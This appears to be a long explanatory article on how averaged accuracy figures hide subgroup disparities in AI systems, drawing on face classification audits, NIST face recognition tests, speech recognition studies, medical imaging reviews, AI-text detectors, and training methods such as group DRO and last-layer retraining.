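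Suppose two of ten patients are ill, and a model ranks them second and tenth. Its average precision is 0.35. Moving the higher-ranked ill patient from second to first raises average precision to 0.60, while moving the other from tenth to ninth raises it only to 0.36. Either change raises AUC from 0.44 to 0.50.

This matters for subgroups because people from a group with a high base rate tend to have higher scores. A developer trying to increase average precision will gain most from fixing mistakes among the highest scores, and so from improving the model for that group. McDermott and colleagues proved this for a limiting case with two groups. If the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated for the group with the lower base rate, then as that base rate approaches zero, the probability that the most valuable single correction involves two members of the other group approaches one.

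Real models are never perfectly calibrated, and real base rates aren't vanishingly small, so the proof alone doesn't show that the effect matters in practice. McDermott and colleagues also ran simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%. When they repeatedly chose the changes that most increased average precision, the group with the higher base rate improved much more, and in the more realistic version, the other group's AUC fell. When they chose changes by overall AUC, both groups improved together.

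The results on real data were weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four data sets common in fairness research, and compared groups by sex and by race. The results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but where the rates differed more, choosing models by average precision favoured the group with the higher rate more than choosing by AUC did. The effect may have been mild because the groups' base rates were closer together than in the simulations.

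McDermott and colleagues still recommend average precision for some tasks, such as picking a few promising molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where false positives are costly and no group of people could be disadvantaged. For cancer screening they prefer AUC, because the cases a screening program misses are those with low scores, and moving them up the ranking raises average precision only slightly.

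## Tests of finished systems, group by group

Arithmetic can set an upper bound on a system's error rate for a subgroup, but measuring the actual rate requires testing. The evaluator runs the finished system, unchanged, on cases with a known right answer and a group label, and ideally reports a confidence interval for each group's result.

A test set that mirrors the population may include too few cases from small groups to give useful results for them. A balanced set, with similar numbers from each group, avoids this problem, but its overall accuracy may not apply to any real population. The groups can also differ in ways unrelated to the label, such as photo quality, so careful evaluators match the groups or check a subset in which conditions were similar.

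### Gender Shades and its sequel

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify people in photographs as male or female. Because existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist made the final rating of each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into lighter and darker halves. They judged sex from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance.

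| Error rate, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program was 94% accurate overall, but it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. The other two programs misclassified one in three, on a task where random guessing is right half the time. Chance can't explain gaps of this size. The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, which gives Microsoft's 20.8% error rate for them a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 26%. Microsoft's program made no mistakes on about 385 lighter-skinned men, so its true error rate for them was probably below 1%.

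The overall figures would have been higher on an older test set. IJB-A, which the US government released in 2015, was 59% lighter-skinned men and only 4% darker-skinned women. If each program had kept the same error rate for each group, overall accuracy on IJB-A would have been about 98% for Microsoft, 97% for Face++ and 95% for IBM.

Some of the African portraits were of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were consistent and whose skin types varied most. In this group, Microsoft's program misclassified 24% of darker-skinned women and made no other mistakes. Its perfect score for lighter-skinned women is less impressive because there were only about 27. The researchers don't conclude that skin colour alone was responsible. Darker skin may be associated with facial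 features or ways of presenting gender that were scarce in the programs' training data.

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly the following February. All three released new versions within about seven months. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini tested these versions on the same portraits, along with products from Amazon and Kairos that the first study had left out (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

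| Error rate, August 2018 | Everyone | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 4.4% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | 6.6% | 22.5% |
| Amazon | 8.7% | 31.4% |

Microsoft and Face++ had nearly closed the gap, and IBM had halved its error rate for darker-skinned women. Overall accuracy did not fall for any of the three. Amazon and Kairos still made about as many mistakes as the other companies' 2017 versions, which fits the idea that publicity pushed the named companies to act. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The three companies could also have tuned their programs to portraits of this kind, and the new versions might do less well on ordinary snapshots.

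IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only predictions with a confidence score of at least 99%, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every prediction. A company can make a subgroup figure look better by choosing what to count, just as the start-up founder could turn an 84% into a 91%.

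### Face recognition

Unlike software that guesses a person's sex, face recognition software compares two photographs, gives them a similarity score, and matches them if the score passes a threshold. It can miss a true match or falsely match two different people. In 2019, NIST reported that most of the algorithms it had tested worked better for some groups than for others. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

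Misses and false matches have different causes, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that summarises its continuing tests. Misses depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can hide the features of a dark-skinned person, and a badly adjusted camera can catch a very tall or short person at an odd angle. False matches happen even with excellent photographs, when an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to everyone in a group. This may be because its training data contained too few members of that group.

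The usual ranking of face recognition algorithms is a poor guide to how evenly false matches fall across groups. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall false match rate, then ranks the algorithms by how many true matches they miss. To measure differences between groups, NIST compares photographs of different people who share a sex, age group and region of birth, and publishes each algorithm's best and worst false match rates across these groups.

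*Face Recognition*, a presentation by the NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026), covers an algorithm whose threshold was set for an overall rate of 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons. The algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of young men from Poland, about 1 in 1,550 pairs from Ghana, and about 1 in 1,600 pairs from Vietnam. A bank that used it to verify customers in Ghana would be much easier to deceive than the overall rate implies.

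The differences can matter more when software searches a whole database for a face, because each search gives it many chances to make a false match. Grother shows a test in which the threshold was meant to produce a false match in 1 of every 500 searches for people who weren't in the database. The rate was 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. If these figures all describe the same set of searches, East Asian women made up at most about 3% of it. An airport in Seoul would see far more false matches than the overall rate suggests. It could raise the threshold, but it would miss more true matches.

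Miss rates can vary considerably by age as well as by race and sex. Grother reports a test of an algorithm from Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, on 3.8 million photographs of travellers. When people were first photographed at ages 12 to 15 and again ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men. It worked best for people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60. Men were easier to recognise than women except in the teenage years, so comparing the sexes without separating ages would have hidden this reversal. Some other companies' algorithms did much better on the same test.

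Some recognition systems treat groups far more evenly. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reported in 2022 that an algorithm from the French company Idemia had almost identical false match rates across groups in NIST's data and ranked fourth for accuracy in several categories. Idemia made the fairness claim itself, but based it on NIST's results. It also said that its algorithm was the fairest of the 100 most accurate, which implies that the other 99 were less even despite their high accuracy.

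Grother states conditions when he describes how accurate face recognition is. He says a search with a recent leading algorithm will always succeed if the database contains a photograph of the person that isn't too old, and if the new image is of reasonable quality and nobody has manipulated it. He also lists exceptions, including twins and demographic differences. A buyer could learn more from this description than from "99.9% accurate".

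### Speech

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested five companies' transcription software on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched clips by length and by the speaker's age and sex, which left 2,141 clips from each group and almost 20 hours of speech in total.

They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says ten words and the software gets one wrong, leaves one out and inserts one, the rate is 30%.

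| Word error rate | White speakers | Black speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (best overall) | 15% | 27% |
| Apple (worst overall) | 23% | 45% |
| Average of all five | 19% | 35% |

On average, the best product made more errors transcribing Black speakers than the worst product made transcribing white speakers. Averages also understate how often the software failed completely. If a transcript with at least half its words wrong is useless, the software failed on 23% of Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6% of white speakers' clips. The average error rate was highest for Black men, at 41%.

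The Black speakers came from three places, and the gap almost disappeared in one of them. In Rochester, New York, their median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. In Princeville, a small town in North Carolina, it was 38%. Koenecke and colleagues counted features of African American Vernacular English in a sample of 150 clips and found the fewest in Rochester and the most in Princeville. Dialect seems to explain the errors better than race does, which a table with only two racial groups would have hidden. However, only 13 speakers were from Rochester, so they may not be representative of the city. The published standard errors for these error rates, at most 0.6 of a percentage point, may also be too small, because they appear to treat every clip as independent even though many come from the same person.

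The subgroup results also helped locate the fault. Koenecke and colleagues found that the products' vocabularies included 98% to 99% of the words each group used. Publicly available language models, which predict the next word in a sentence, predicted Black speakers' words slightly better than white speakers' words. But when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, the gap in transcription errors was just as large. The researchers concluded that the software had trouble with the sounds of Black speakers' speech, and recommended training it on more varied recordings.

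These error rates are all much higher than the ones companies were advertising. According to Built In, a technology news site, Google announced a word error rate of 4.9% in 2017. Even with white speakers, the best product in the audit had three times that error rate, probably in part because people mumble and interrupt themselves in interviews. The advertised figure would therefore also have misled white customers who relied on it, though less badly.

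Later tests have shown that recording conditions can matter at least as much as who is speaking. *Decoding disparities* (2024) tested four systems on conversations between home-care nurses and their Black and white patients. The most accurate, a general-purpose product from Amazon, had a mean word error rate of 59% and a median of 39%, so the overall figure depends on which of the two a vendor reports. The rate was 86% for remarks of fewer than five words and 37% for those of more than eleven. A nurse asking yes-or-no questions would get very poor transcripts of the answers, whatever the patient's race.

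Software that identifies people by their voices is also more accurate for some groups than for others. *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* (2022) reports average accuracies of 78% for white speakers, 70% for Latinx speakers, 66% for Black speakers and 61% for Asian speakers. The commercial product in the test could handle only 24 users at once, so its results come from very few people.

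### Medical images and screening

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) combines results from 18 studies of AI systems that diagnose skin lesions from images, with more than 70,000 test images in total. The pooled AUC was 0.88 overall, 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin. The overall figure is close to the one for lighter skin, as one would expect if most of the images showed lighter skin.

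| | AUC |
|---|---|
| Overall | 0.88 |
| Lighter skin | 0.89 |
| Darker skin | 0.82 |
| Specialist clinics | 0.90 |
| Community care | 0.85 |
| Smartphone photographs | 0.81 |

The gap between specialist clinics and smartphones is slightly larger than the gap between skin tones. Someone with dark skin who photographs a mole at home may face both disadvantages, but Tjiu and Lu don't report results for the two factors combined, so their results don't show whether the disadvantages add together. The pooled AUC rose from about 0.83 in 2020–2021 to 0.89 in 2024–2025. That increase would roughly offset the skin-tone gap if patients with darker skin benefited fully, but the figures don't show whether they did.

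Only six of the 18 studies gave results by skin tone. Some didn't record skin type directly, so Tjiu and Lu also accepted descriptions such as "African descent" and, where they thought it safe, inferred skin tone from the country. A comparison based on such labels could partly reflect differences between hospitals and cameras. AUCs for separate groups can also mislead for statistical reasons.

For other kinds of medical imaging, recent reviews agree that gaps exist but give little idea of their size. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 American studies and found several in which AI missed more disease or was less accurate for minority patients, particularly Black and Hispanic ones. The studies were too different to combine into one estimate. Their selection was also odd, since the review's rules both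 allow and exclude narrative reviews, and one of the 27 studies is about waiting times in children's emergency departments. The review is better evidence that researchers have repeatedly found gaps than that gaps are typical of the products hospitals buy.

One of the better examples of a tool without a clear gap is SenseToKnow, a tablet app that screens young children for autism. Arslan and Gül (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)*, found 16 studies of such tools, and only SenseToKnow had stable accuracy across sex, race and ethnicity. In a test on 475 children during routine check-ups, it had a sensitivity of 88% and an AUC of 0.90. The sample was small and only some of the children were autistic, so the test could have missed a moderate gap in sensitivity between ethnic groups.

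SenseToKnow had a lower AUC than a South Korean system that analyses videos of children, which had the highest in the review at 0.996. The South Korean developers tested their system on 95 children at a single centre and published no results by sex or ethnicity. Arslan and Gül warn that the highest figures came from small studies that compared children who already had a diagnosis with typically developing ones, which is much easier than finding autistic children in the general population.

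Another model in the review predicts autism from the health records of 780,610 Israeli children. Its AUC was 0.86 overall but 0.82 for boys alone. Doctors diagnose autism more often in boys, so a model can correctly rank many autistic boys above non-autistic girls from sex alone. That may be why the overall figure is higher. If so, this is a milder version of the problem with a pneumonia model that could detect which hospital an X-ray came from.

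### Language models and AI-text detectors

Language models are much less accurate in some languages than in others, but newer models have narrowed some of these gaps. In tests reported in OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored about 54 percentage points lower on school science questions in Hausa, a West African language, than in English. For GPT-4o the difference was under 20 points. A Hausa speaker would still get far more wrong answers than the English score suggests, although accuracy improved much more in Hausa than in English. OpenAI also tested GPT-4o on questions spoken in a range of human voices and found that it did only marginally worse than with the company's own standard voices.

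Translated questions test only part of what users in other countries need. A model can answer a science question correctly in Hausa and still give wrong answers about Nigerian law or misinterpret the tone of a request.

Detectors of AI-written text have produced one of the widest gaps between groups. Weixin Liang and colleagues, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English-language test and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors classified nearly all of the American essays correctly, but on average they wrongly labelled 61% of the language-test essays as AI-written.

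The likely reason is that many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the language-test essays, the average false positive rate fell to about 12%.

A detector can avoid this gap. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), Yang Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. But they were trained and tested on the same kind of essay, with plenty of non-native writers in the data. A university that buys a general-purpose detector doesn't have that assurance. If the allegations about Workado's "98 percent" claim are right, its customers didn't have it either. The vendor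 would need to test the detector again on the university's own students, and repeat the test whenever the detector changed.

### Are the most accurate systems also the most even?

Several of these tests suggest that more accurate systems have smaller gaps between groups. If that were reliably true, a buyer could get the fairest product by choosing the one with the highest overall accuracy. In the August 2018 retest, the five companies ranked in the same order for overall accuracy and for accuracy on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's transcription software had the lowest error rate in 2020 and a gap of 12 points between white and Black speakers, while Apple's had the highest error rate and a gap of 22 points. In NIST's 2019 tests of database searches, the algorithms with the most even false match rates were also among the most accurate.

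Part of this is arithmetic, since the error rates of large groups can't differ by much when a system makes few errors overall. Improvements that help everybody, such as better training data, will also lower the worst-served group's error rate by the most percentage points, because that group has the most errors to remove. When Microsoft, IBM and Face++ updated their products in 2018, error rates fell by 18 to 30 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men.

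But the shortcut worked in 2018 largely because the test set was balanced. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in it and accounted for more than half of every company's errors. Amazon's errors on them added almost seven points to its overall error rate. In a test set with the mix of people in IJB-A, the same error rate for darker-skinned women would have added little more than one point, and a rival that was slightly more accurate for white men could have scored higher overall than a much fairer product.

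Even on a balanced test set, the product with the highest overall accuracy may not be the most accurate for a particular buyer. In 2017, Microsoft's program had a lower overall error rate than Face++, but its error rate for darker-skinned men was more than eight times as high. Face++ would have been more accurate for a company whose staff were all darker-skinned and less than about 28% female. IBM and Face++ differed by two percentage points in overall accuracy, but their error rates for darker-skinned women were almost equally high, so choosing the more accurate of the two would have made little difference to the group both programs misclassified most often.

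As with the office lock, gaps can look different as ratios. Apple's software made 1.96 times as many errors with Black speakers as with white ones, and Microsoft's made 1.8 times as many, so by that measure the more accurate product was hardly fairer. For someone dictating letters, the difference in percentage points probably matters more, because it determines how many extra corrections they must make. For someone at risk of a false match with a criminal, the ratio may matter more, because errors that are rare for everyone can still fall mainly on one group. When software runs millions of searches, even rare errors affect many people.

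A high overall figure is therefore reasonable evidence of a small gap between groups if the vendor tested all the products on the same data, every important group made up a good share of that data, and the figure counts the errors that cause harm. The autism tools fail the first condition because each was tested on different children. The medical images may well fail the second, and face-recognition rankings fail the third when the harm comes from false matches. A buyer can check these conditions only by learning who was in the test set, and a vendor that knows this can usually calculate the subgroup results too.

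### Effects in use and missing labels

A test of a finished system measures its mistakes, but the consequences depend on what people do with the output. *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) studied African Americans' experiences with voice technology. Participants felt "othered" when it misunderstood them, a harm that a word error rate doesn't capture. Even at equal error rates, a group that can't easily type instead might suffer more than one that can.

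In police work, the tested error rate may not apply. Grother explains that investigators often set the software to return a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight closest faces, however low their scores are. If the suspect isn't in the database, all eight are wrong, so the false alarm rate is 100% for every group. Whether an innocent person gets into trouble then depends on the officer who reviews the list, and people are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces. By March 2026, mistaken face matches had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Tests of British police systems at the thresholds officers use are more realistic than laboratory rankings, but they don't cover what officers do next either.

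Evaluators also can't find a gap between groups that nobody has labelled. Ohmachi, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic acromegaly detection using deep learning on hand images*, built a model that uses photographs of hands to detect acromegaly, a hormonal disorder that enlarges them. It had an AUC of 0.96 and did better than specialists. All the patients came from 15 Japanese centres, and age and sex were the only demographic data the researchers collected from everyone. They suggest using the model at public health check-ups, but clinics in other countries couldn't tell from the published results whether it works on darker skin or on the hands of lifelong manual workers.

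Some groups are hard to label because they don't correspond to the usual demographic traits. Apple says a random stranger has about a one in a million chance of unlocking someone's phone with Face ID, and warns that the risk is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. About 0.7% of Americans are identical twins. They come from every race, region and age group, so a test that sorted people only by those traits would spread the twins thinly across all its groups.

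## Training experiments: what selecting for average accuracy does to subgroups

Comparing commercial products can reveal a subgroup gap, but because the products differ in data, design and purpose, it can't show whether developers caused the gap by choosing the model with the highest average accuracy. A training experiment can show this, because the researcher keeps the data fixed, changes only the training goal or the rule for choosing a model, and then measures each group's accuracy on new cases.

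### How a shortcut raises the average

Standard training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on the training examples. If an incidental feature accompanies the right answer in most of them, a model that relies on this feature will have a low average error and will fail mainly on the few examples where the feature doesn't match the answer. Researchers call the feature a shortcut and its link to the answer a spurious correlation. The pneumonia model that could probably tell which hospital an X-ray came from had this kind of shortcut.

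Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a test called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The model has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training images are over water and most landbirds are over land, so the background alone is usually enough to classify the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, and a model that got all 56 wrong would lose 1.2 points of overall accuracy.

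With standard training, an image-recognition network classified 97.3% of new images correctly, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The same pattern appeared in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and very few of the images showed blond men. Overall accuracy was 94.8%, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

The networks had correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, so a developer who compared the groups' training accuracy would have found almost no gap. The gap appeared only on new images, because the networks had memorised the rare examples without learning anything from them that applied to other images.

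### Training for the worst-off group

Sagawa and colleagues compared standard training with group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which has a different goal:

- Standard training minimises the average error over all examples.
- Group DRO minimises the average error of whichever group has the highest.

At each step, group DRO picks a group at random and takes an example from it. The larger the model's error on that example, the more weight the group gets in later steps. The method then adjusts the model in proportion to the group's weight. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not when the trained model is used.

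Changing the goal alone raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but left it at 41.1% on the celebrity portraits. A network that has memorised its training images makes almost no error on them in any group, so group DRO has little to improve. It did better on both tasks when the researchers prevented memorisation, either by stopping training early or by adding a strong penalty on large weights.

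| Waterbirds | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard training, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty, adjustment for small groups | 93.7% | 90.5% |

The adjustment in the last row makes the method give more weight to small groups, whose accuracy drops more between training and test. With the strong penalty alone, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest.

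A developer choosing from this table by overall accuracy would pick the model with 97.4% over both models with a worst-group accuracy above 80%, so in this experiment selecting for average accuracy harms the worst-off group.

The developer may still have chosen well. Out of 1,000 images in the same proportions as the training set, about 12 show a waterbird on land. The model in the last row gets only about four more of those 12 right than the model with standard training, but it makes 63 mistakes overall, compared with 27. As with models A and B, the choice depends on how serious mistakes about the rare group are and how common that group will be in use.

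The trade-off was much better for the portraits, where group DRO with the penalty and the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 87.8% while lowering overall accuracy by 1.4 points.

### Newer methods and group labels

Many development teams can't use group DRO because they don't know the sex or race of the people in their data. Later methods need fewer labels. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares worst-group accuracy on the two image tasks and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or harmless. Its groups depend on which identities a comment mentions.

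| Method | Group labels needed for | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nothing | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| XRM with group DRO | Nothing | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| ProME | Validation data | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |

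Wang and colleagues took every result except their own from earlier papers with different set-ups, so a difference of a point or two between methods means little. Standard training, for example, scores 74.9% on Waterbirds in their comparison, 60.0% in the first experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, and 56.5% in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), which used a smaller network. But all the alternatives beat standard training by wide margins on all three tasks.

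Classifying comments is the closest of the three tasks to a product in use. The model in *Fisher-Glass Learning* correctly classified only 44% of harmless comments that mentioned Black people. A website that used it to remove toxic comments would delete more than half of these harmless ones.

Last-layer retraining is the simplest of the newer methods. A developer trains a network in the usual way, then freezes everything except the final layer and refits that layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. The final layer turns the network's internal features into an answer. Refitting it works because standard training often learns the useful features, such as the shape of the bird, but gives the background too much weight in the final answer. Wang and colleagues' method, ProME, also ends with this step. Four versions of its first stage differed by 12 points in worst-group accuracy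 on Waterbirds before the refit and by about one point afterwards.

The refit needs enough fresh examples of the small group. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% when Wang and colleagues reused the Waterbirds training images, which included 56 waterbirds on land, and 92.5% when they used separate images. For the portraits, where the smallest group had 1,387 training examples, the difference was under two percentage points.

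XRM infers the groups, so it would suit a team that can't collect demographic data, though the team would still need some labelled test cases to check whether it had worked. No method can make up for a group that is entirely missing from the training data. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 82.2% to 27.6% when the training set contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water.

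### Does the best model stay the best elsewhere?

There is good evidence that the model with the highest overall accuracy is often also the best for other populations. If this were always true, nobody would need special training methods. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on new cases from the same source as its training data with its accuracy on cases from elsewhere. Accuracy was usually lower elsewhere, but the models stayed in almost the same order. On a scale that stretches out the values near 0% and 100%, the results lay close to a straight line, which accounted for over 97% of the variation in most of the comparisons.

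In one of these comparisons, which is directly about subgroups, Miller and colleagues tested models on satellite images from later years and recorded each model's accuracy in the region where it did worst. Home accuracy predicted this figure almost perfectly across 162 models, so a developer who chose the most accurate model would also have chosen well for the worst-served region.

Shortcuts weaken this relationship. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of six image collections, in which a minority typically made up 10% of the training images. Three collections contained a shortcut, such as cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. In the collections without a shortcut, models with higher overall accuracy tended to do better on the minority too. In the other three, there was a range in which models that did better on the majority consistently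 did worse on the minority. Because overall accuracy is a weighted mean, such a model would still score higher with a 10% minority as long as the minority lost less than nine points for each point the majority gained.

To check that the shortcut was responsible, Liang and colleagues kept the number of images and the sizes of the two groups fixed and varied only how closely the shortcut followed the right answer. The more closely it did, the more the relationship between majority and minority accuracy bent away from a straight line. They suggest that developers who use automated tools to pick a model should first plot the two accuracies against each other for all the candidates.

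Shortcuts also make it harder to predict accuracy on new, unlabelled data. One method assumes that if several models agree on the answers, they are probably right. Liang and colleagues found that it overestimates accuracy when the models share a shortcut, because they then give the same wrong answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found similar failures in other prediction methods on data with strong spurious correlations, but not when the subgroups were different kinds of object.

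### What averages hide at a new hospital

Even when home accuracy predicts overall accuracy elsewhere, it may not do so for everyone there. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for the exceptions in seven comparisons, using data on chest X-rays, tissue slides, wildlife photographs and online comments, among others. Their search had four steps:

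1. Train between 710 and 4,200 varied models on the home data and record each one's home accuracy.
2. Record which cases from the new setting each model gets right.
3. Search for a set of those cases, of a chosen size, on which models with higher home accuracy do as badly as possible compared with the others.
4. Check the result on models that played no part in the search.

For chest X-rays, models' accuracy in the original setting had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on all 71,433 images from the new setting. But on a selected subset of 55,000 of those images, the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate in the original setting tended to be less accurate on the subset.

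The often-quoted range of 6% to 75% is the share of new cases in the largest set for which the correlation was still about −0.3 or lower, not the share that the models got wrong. It was 6% for a collection of drawings and photographs of objects, about half for online comments, and 75% for chest X-rays. A correlation of −0.3 is fairly weak, since differences in home accuracy then account for only about 9% of the variation between models. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article from the researchers' own university, reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second, which is a stronger claim than these correlations support.

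An imaginary pair of models illustrates how a large set can coexist with a good overall result.

| Accuracy at the new hospital | Selected 75% of patients | Other 25% | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with lower home accuracy | 80% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Model with higher home accuracy | 78% | 80% | 78.5% |

The second model is only two points worse for three-quarters of the patients and far better for the rest, so a hospital that knew this might still choose it.

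Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks, because a search over so many cases might find a set like this in any data. Randomly chosen sets kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero in sets of the most often misclassified cases, so the search wasn't just collecting difficult images. The result also held, though less strongly, when the search used one family of network designs and the check used another.

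These checks show that the pattern carries over to new models, but they used the images the search had picked, so they don't show whether it carries over to new patients. A hospital would also struggle to tell which of its patients belong to the set. The selected X-rays differed from the full collection in the patients' sex and race and in some clinical findings, but some of the differences were small. For example, one category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images.

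The pattern did not appear in general-purpose vision-language models that were not trained specifically on the home data. Their accuracies on the home data and on the selected cases had correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues don't take this as proof that such models avoid shortcuts, because both settings may have been equally new to the models, or the public images may already have been in their training data.

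### Many models with the same accuracy

Developers can often train many models that are almost equally accurate, which is called model multiplicity. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, defines the "set of accurate models" as all those whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. If the best model is wrong 3% of the time and the developer will tolerate one extra percentage point, the set includes every model with an error of 4% or less. Adding a requirement, such as a limit on the gap between subgroups, lowers accuracy by more than that one point only if no model in the set meets it.

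Models in the set can differ widely in how well they perform on particular groups. In the Waterbirds experiment, two models with overall accuracies of 97.3% and 97.4% differed by 17 points in worst-group accuracy. Miller and colleagues found an even wider spread in tumour detection on tissue slides. Among models with a home accuracy of 95%, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. A developer who looked only at home accuracy would have had no way to choose between them.

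Model multiplicity matters in American discrimination law. An employer can be liable for a selection method that disproportionately rejects one group, even if nobody intended it to. If the employer shows that the method serves a business need, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have served the same need. Model multiplicity makes such an alternative more likely to exist. In a draft paper, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) draws on work by Emily Black and others who argue that developers have a legal duty to search for one.

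The legal test usually compares how often each group is selected, so a model with more equal error rates won't necessarily pass it. Also, if a developer trains 100 models and picks the one with the smallest gap on a test set with ten ill minority patients, much of the apparent improvement will be luck. The developer needs a fresh test set to find out how much is real.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

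Sanderson and colleagues conclude from the literature that fairness measures never improve accuracy and typically reduce it. There is a mathematical reason to expect this, since a fairness requirement rules out some of the available models, and the best remaining model can't be better than the best of the full set. But this holds only for one measure on one dataset, and only if developers find the best model each time, which in practice they often don't. With the strong penalty, group DRO had higher overall accuracy on Waterbirds than standard training did (96.6% versus 95.7%).

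Sagawa and colleagues also searched more widely for the best settings of each method, then compared the two on both image tasks and on MultiNLI, a language task. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often appear in contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut.

| | Overall, standard training | Overall, group DRO | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, group DRO |
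|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

How large these losses in overall accuracy seem depends on how they are described. On Waterbirds, overall accuracy fell by only 3.5 points, but the number of mistakes more than doubled. On MultiNLI, the number of mistakes rose by only about 8%. Without the penalty, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points with no loss of overall accuracy. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ also reduced their errors on darker-skinned women in 2018 without losing overall accuracy, but they may have used more or better data, which these experiments held fixed.

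Cofone argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because accuracy is measured against labels that may be biased. Suppose 30 of 100 majority patients and 30 of 100 minority patients have a disease, but doctors have diagnosed all 30 in the majority and only 20 in the minority. A model that reproduces the doctors' records has a measured accuracy of 100%. A fairer model that finds all 60 ill patients disagrees with the records ten times, so its measured accuracy is 95%. Measured against who is actually ill, the fairer model is 100% accurate and the first model is 95% accurate.

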